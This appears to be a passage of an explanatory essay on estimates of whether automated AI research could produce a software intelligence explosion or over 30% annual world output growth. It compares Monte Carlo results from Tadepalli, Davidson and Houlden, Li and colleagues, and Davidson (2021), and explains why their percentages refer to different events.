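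Searching faster doesn't change k in this model. An AI that recognised half of all techniques as hopeless without testing them would double its effective number of attempts, which raises δ but doesn't change φ. Returns could be worse than the power law implies. If very good techniques are so rare that each improvement of the same size takes ten times as many attempts as the last, r falls towards zero as technology advances.

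If human researchers are slow mainly because they have so much to learn (the burden of knowledge), r should be higher for automated research than it has been historically, especially in old fields with a large literature. If good ideas are running out, r should stay at its historical value or fall. AI research is a young field in which newcomers can reach the frontier within a few years, so the burden of knowledge probably explains less of its diminishing returns than in physics or medicine, and removing it would raise r less.

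## The probability of explosive growth when the parameters are uncertain

Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, so no single best estimate can settle whether the loop would accelerate. Several researchers have instead given each parameter a range of values and calculated how often the condition for acceleration holds. Their percentages are not directly comparable because they refer to different events.

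### From a range to a probability

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain parameter, with likelier values coming up more often, and checks whether the condition for explosive growth holds. It repeats this thousands of times, and the estimated probability is the share of draws in which it holds.

Take the condition r > 1. Tadepalli lists a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, based on image recognition. Suppose, as an illustration, that r has a 90% chance of lying in that range and is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The logarithm then has a mean of ln 1.2 = 0.18 and a standard deviation of (ln 3)/1.645 = 0.67, so

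P(r > 1) = Φ(0.18/0.67) = 0.61

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Out of 10,000 draws, about 6,100 would exceed 1, and repeating the exercise would rarely change that count by more than 100 or so.

The choice of distribution affects the probability far more than this sampling error does. If the median falls to 0.9 and the spread stays the same, the probability drops to 0.44. The table also shows results for different spreads.

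| Median of r | 90% range: a factor of 1.5 either way | A factor of 3 either way | A factor of 10 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 77% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 44% | 47% |

Ignorance pulls the answer towards 50%. Someone who knows almost nothing about r but centres the guess near 1 will report roughly even odds.

### Why more AI researchers and abler ones are both necessary

In the standard idea production function, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the function with a task model like that of Aghion and colleagues, with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers.

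Software progress raises both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent attempt as equivalent to many adequate ones that each use less compute. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the automated tasks add to research output.

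Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers. The table shows how many researchers it would take to do the same work without AI, at Tadepalli's σ of 0.61.

| Size of the AI workforce | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researcher-equivalents | 430 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 550 | 6,800 | 10,100 |
| Unlimited | 590 | 37,000 | 13 million |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making the AI workforce ten times larger raises research input by little more than a quarter. But with 1,000 AI researchers, extending AI from 90% to 99% of tasks does not increase research input, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. Total research input cannot exceed the combined human and AI workforce.

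For progress to keep accelerating, capability and efficiency must therefore each improve fast enough. Tadepalli measures both in the same way as r:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

capability returns = g_H / [(1 − σ) g_R]

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_H is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research input. The factor 1 − σ appears because a given fall in the human share raises the human limit on research by more when σ is higher. Progress accelerates without end if both ratios exceed 1, and the lower ratio determines how quickly. The human share never reaches zero in this model, so an explosion doesn't require full automation.

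### How Tadepalli estimates the two returns

The estimate of efficiency growth is a weighted average of four sources. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which was 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements. The other half is split equally among the training of language models (2.7-fold), image recognition (2.5-fold) and the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale (1.1-fold). The average is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 in natural logarithms. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

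This estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. A geometric average of the same four logarithmic rates, with the same weights, gives growth of only about twofold a year and returns of 0.83. If research input includes computing power for experiments, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the returns are 0.80. The data also cover different periods, as the staff figures start in late 2022 and the science-question data in April 2024.

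Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Among METR's tasks longer than four hours, the share of working time in tasks longer than T is roughly proportional to T^(−1.31), so each doubling of the horizon would let AI automate 60% of the remaining human work.

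Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the horizon's growth to software, because part of the growth came from larger training runs, which need more chips. Software alone would still remove about 69% of the remaining human share every year. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

The rate of 69% a year is about 40 times Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the rate at which machines took over tasks in American business after 1950. Software research may well be easier to automate than a whole economy, but the evidence is limited. The exponent of 1.31 comes from 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the exponent to 0.52. With the other values unchanged, the capability condition still holds at 0.52 and fails only below about 0.38, where each doubling of the horizon removes less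 than 23% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks.

### What 49% of draws means

Tadepalli takes 200,000 draws of the six inputs: growth in efficiency, in research input and in the time horizon; the software share; the task-length exponent; and σ.

| | Median | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
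| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for explosive growth in 49% of draws. In 37% only capability does, in 7% only efficiency does, and in the remaining 7% neither does. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. GovAI, the research organisation that employs Tadepalli, lists the paper as a pre-print.

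The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, as it has the lower returns in 80% of draws. Its growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty. An acceleration occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate exactly would, on average, remove 45% of the variance in whether an acceleration occurs. Learning the growth rate of research input would remove 11%, and no other parameter would remove more than 2%.

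The growth of the time horizon contributes almost nothing, but only because its range is narrow. The range covers the statistical error in METR's trend but not the possibility that the trend doesn't apply to real research, which seems the larger risk.

At the baseline values, a policy that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them to 1 and prevent the explosion in the model. Tadepalli concludes that a government wanting to slow frontier AI could target efficiency before capability. But the 95% range for efficiency returns spans more than a factor of five, so regulators couldn't tell whether a 6% cut had been enough, or even necessary.

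### How fast and how far a software explosion would go

Davidson and Houlden start from AI that already does all AI research, a case outside Tadepalli's model. Their Monte Carlo simulation estimates the size of the explosion, so it needs a range for how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. To choose the range, they asked various people how AI software could become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much it might do so, then had others review the results. They repeatedly call these estimates especially speculative. In an online discussion of the paper, they conceded that the uncertainty about the limit is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

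The limit matters so much because, without one, an accelerating loop that produces large gains usually goes on to produce infinite ones. With the lognormal distribution for r above, λ equal to 1 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes one month, efficiency without a limit rises at least a thousandfold within a year in 64% of draws, a millionfold in 55% and a trillionfold in 53%. It becomes infinite within the year in almost exactly the same 53%. So in more than half of the draws, r determines only that software reaches its limit within a year, and the size of the explosion depends entirely on where that limit is.

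The time to a blow-up depends at least as much on the starting pace as on r. If the first doubling takes three months instead of one, the share of draws with a blow-up within a year falls from 53% to 30%. If it takes six months, the share is zero, because with λ = 1 each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, so the doublings take at least a year in total.

### When the explosion would come, and when an observer could tell

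In Li and colleagues' model, ideas arrive at random, and the average wait for the next one falls in proportion to A^(−ε) as software improves. The blow-up date is therefore uncertain even when all the parameters are known.

This affects how early people would have to prepare. When each idea doubles A and ε is 0.39, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, but there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.1 times. If a safety measure takes a year to put in place and must be ready before the blow-up with 95% probability, work on it has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. That paper's running example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet this requirement.

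The deterministic blow-up date is 1/(ε g0), where g0 is the initial growth rate, so it becomes extremely late when ε is just above zero. Suppose g0 is 2% a year and ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The median date is then 100 years away, but there is a 10% chance that it is more than 500 years away and a 1% chance that it is more than 5,000. The average is infinite, even though every path in the calculation has a singularity. Li and colleagues prove that the average is also infinite in their random model whenever the probability density of ε is positive at zero, as it is in this example. A forecast of the date should give a median and a range, because the average may be infinite.

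They also calculate how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from exponential growth. Under exponential growth, equal-sized ideas arrive at a constant average rate. In an explosion, each idea raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage. Let ℓ be the logarithm of that increase, which is ε times the logarithm of the factor by which an idea improves A. To limit the chance of error to 5%, an observer needs to see about

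n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

ideas. The next table applies this formula with ε = 0.39 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Average time until then | Average time to blow-up | Improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 16.7 months | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | 17 months | 16-fold |
| 100% | 8 | 17 months | 19 months | 256-fold |

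The observer recognises the acceleration with more than half of the time left if progress comes in many small steps, but with only about two months left if it comes in doublings. The formula is an approximation for small steps, so the last row is a rough estimate.

A real observer would do worse than this idealised one, who sees every useful idea as it arrives and knows both the original arrival rate and exactly how fast it would rise in an explosion. People outside AI companies see model releases and benchmark scores instead. A weaker feedback loop is also harder to recognise, since dividing ε by eight quadruples the number of ideas needed to detect it.

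### Davidson's estimate for the world economy

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considered explosive growth in economic output instead of software. He defined it as gross world product, the combined output of all countries, growing by more than 30% a year, and put the probability that this happens by 2100 above 10%.

Davidson reached this probability by combining two judgements, not by running a simulation. He gave more than a 30% chance that AI able to replace human workers arrives in time, and more than a one in three chance that growth then explodes. The first figure was a compromise between very different forecasts. For human-level AI by 2080, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's draft report gave about 70%, while his own earlier framework, based on past technologies, gave about 15%. Multiplied by one in three, those two forecasts would give a 23% and a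 5% chance of explosive growth.

The second figure is based mainly on growth models in which machines replace labour, and on the historical record. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so anyone who ruled out growth far above all earlier rates would have been wrong repeatedly. Davidson weighed this evidence against tasks that resist automation and bottlenecks such as regulation, raw materials and slow physical experiments. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on that question.

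Davidson's 10% estimate predates the systems that now do much of the coding at AI companies. Newer evidence bears mostly on whether the required AI will arrive this century. Even if its arrival were certain, the probability of explosive growth would rise only to his conditional estimate of one in three or more. Erdil and Besiroglu's later judgement of roughly even odds is also conditional on such AI, so it should be compared with Davidson's one in three, not his 10%.

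### Different events with similar names

| Estimate | Event | What it takes as given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, overall | World output grows by over 30% a year by 2100 | Nothing about when AI arrives | Over 10% |
| Davidson, conditional | The same | AI that can replace human workers | Over 1 in 3 |
| Lognormal example | r exceeds 1 | Full automation of AI research | 61% |
| Tadepalli | AI progress accelerates without end on fixed chips and staff | Past trends continue, and experiments need no extra chips | 49% of draws |
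| Li and colleagues | Software reaches infinity at a finite date | ε is above zero | Certain, with a random date |

None of these events implies all the others. A software loop with r above 1 could reach its limit after a thousandfold gain while a shortage of robots and power stations still held back most of the economy. World output could grow by 30% a year without a singularity, as it does in models where AI workers simply build more AI workers.

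Averaging the percentages would therefore be wrong, as would treating 49% as an update of Davidson's 10%. To estimate the chance that a software acceleration leads to 30% growth, one would multiply 49%, or a better figure, by the chance that such an acceleration spreads to physical work, which none of these papers estimates.

### What the draws leave out

A simulation varies a model's parameters but keeps its equations, so it can badly understate uncertainty. Davidson compares two growth forecasts whose ranges nearly exclude each other. A model by David Roodman, fitted to 12,000 years of world output, put the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Economists in a survey expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which implies well under a 1% chance of explosive growth.

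The disagreement comes from the assumptions. Roodman's model implicitly assumes that extra output produces extra people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. Widening the range of any parameter in the model would not have represented the possibility that this link had ended. The survey gave economists growth data for the twentieth century only and did not include a question about explosive growth.

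The same problem affects the 49% probability that software alone can sustain an explosion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that research needs near-frontier experiments that no amount of AI labour can replace. Software alone then can't sustain an explosion in half of the cases, and the probability falls to about 25%. But Tadepalli's model may also miss a route to an explosion, because it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain.

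Correlation between the parameters has a limited effect here. Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, but the same algorithm may make AI both cheaper to run and able to do longer tasks. Both returns would exceed 1 in 56% of draws if they were as positively correlated as possible, and in 41% if they were as negatively correlated as possible. Correlation matters more when explosive growth depends on overcoming many separate obstacles, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's list of nine objections.

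The probability depends most on where the threshold falls in the prior, the distribution assumed before any new data arrive. Tadepalli's median for efficiency returns is 1.07, which puts the threshold almost in the middle, so small changes to the median change the probability a great deal. With the geometric average above, the efficiency condition holds in about a third of draws instead of 56%. Better data could change that share much more. If efficiency turned out to improve 1.5-fold a year, the condition would fail at every rate of research growth in Tadepalli's range, while at threefold a year it would hold in more than nine draws out of ten.
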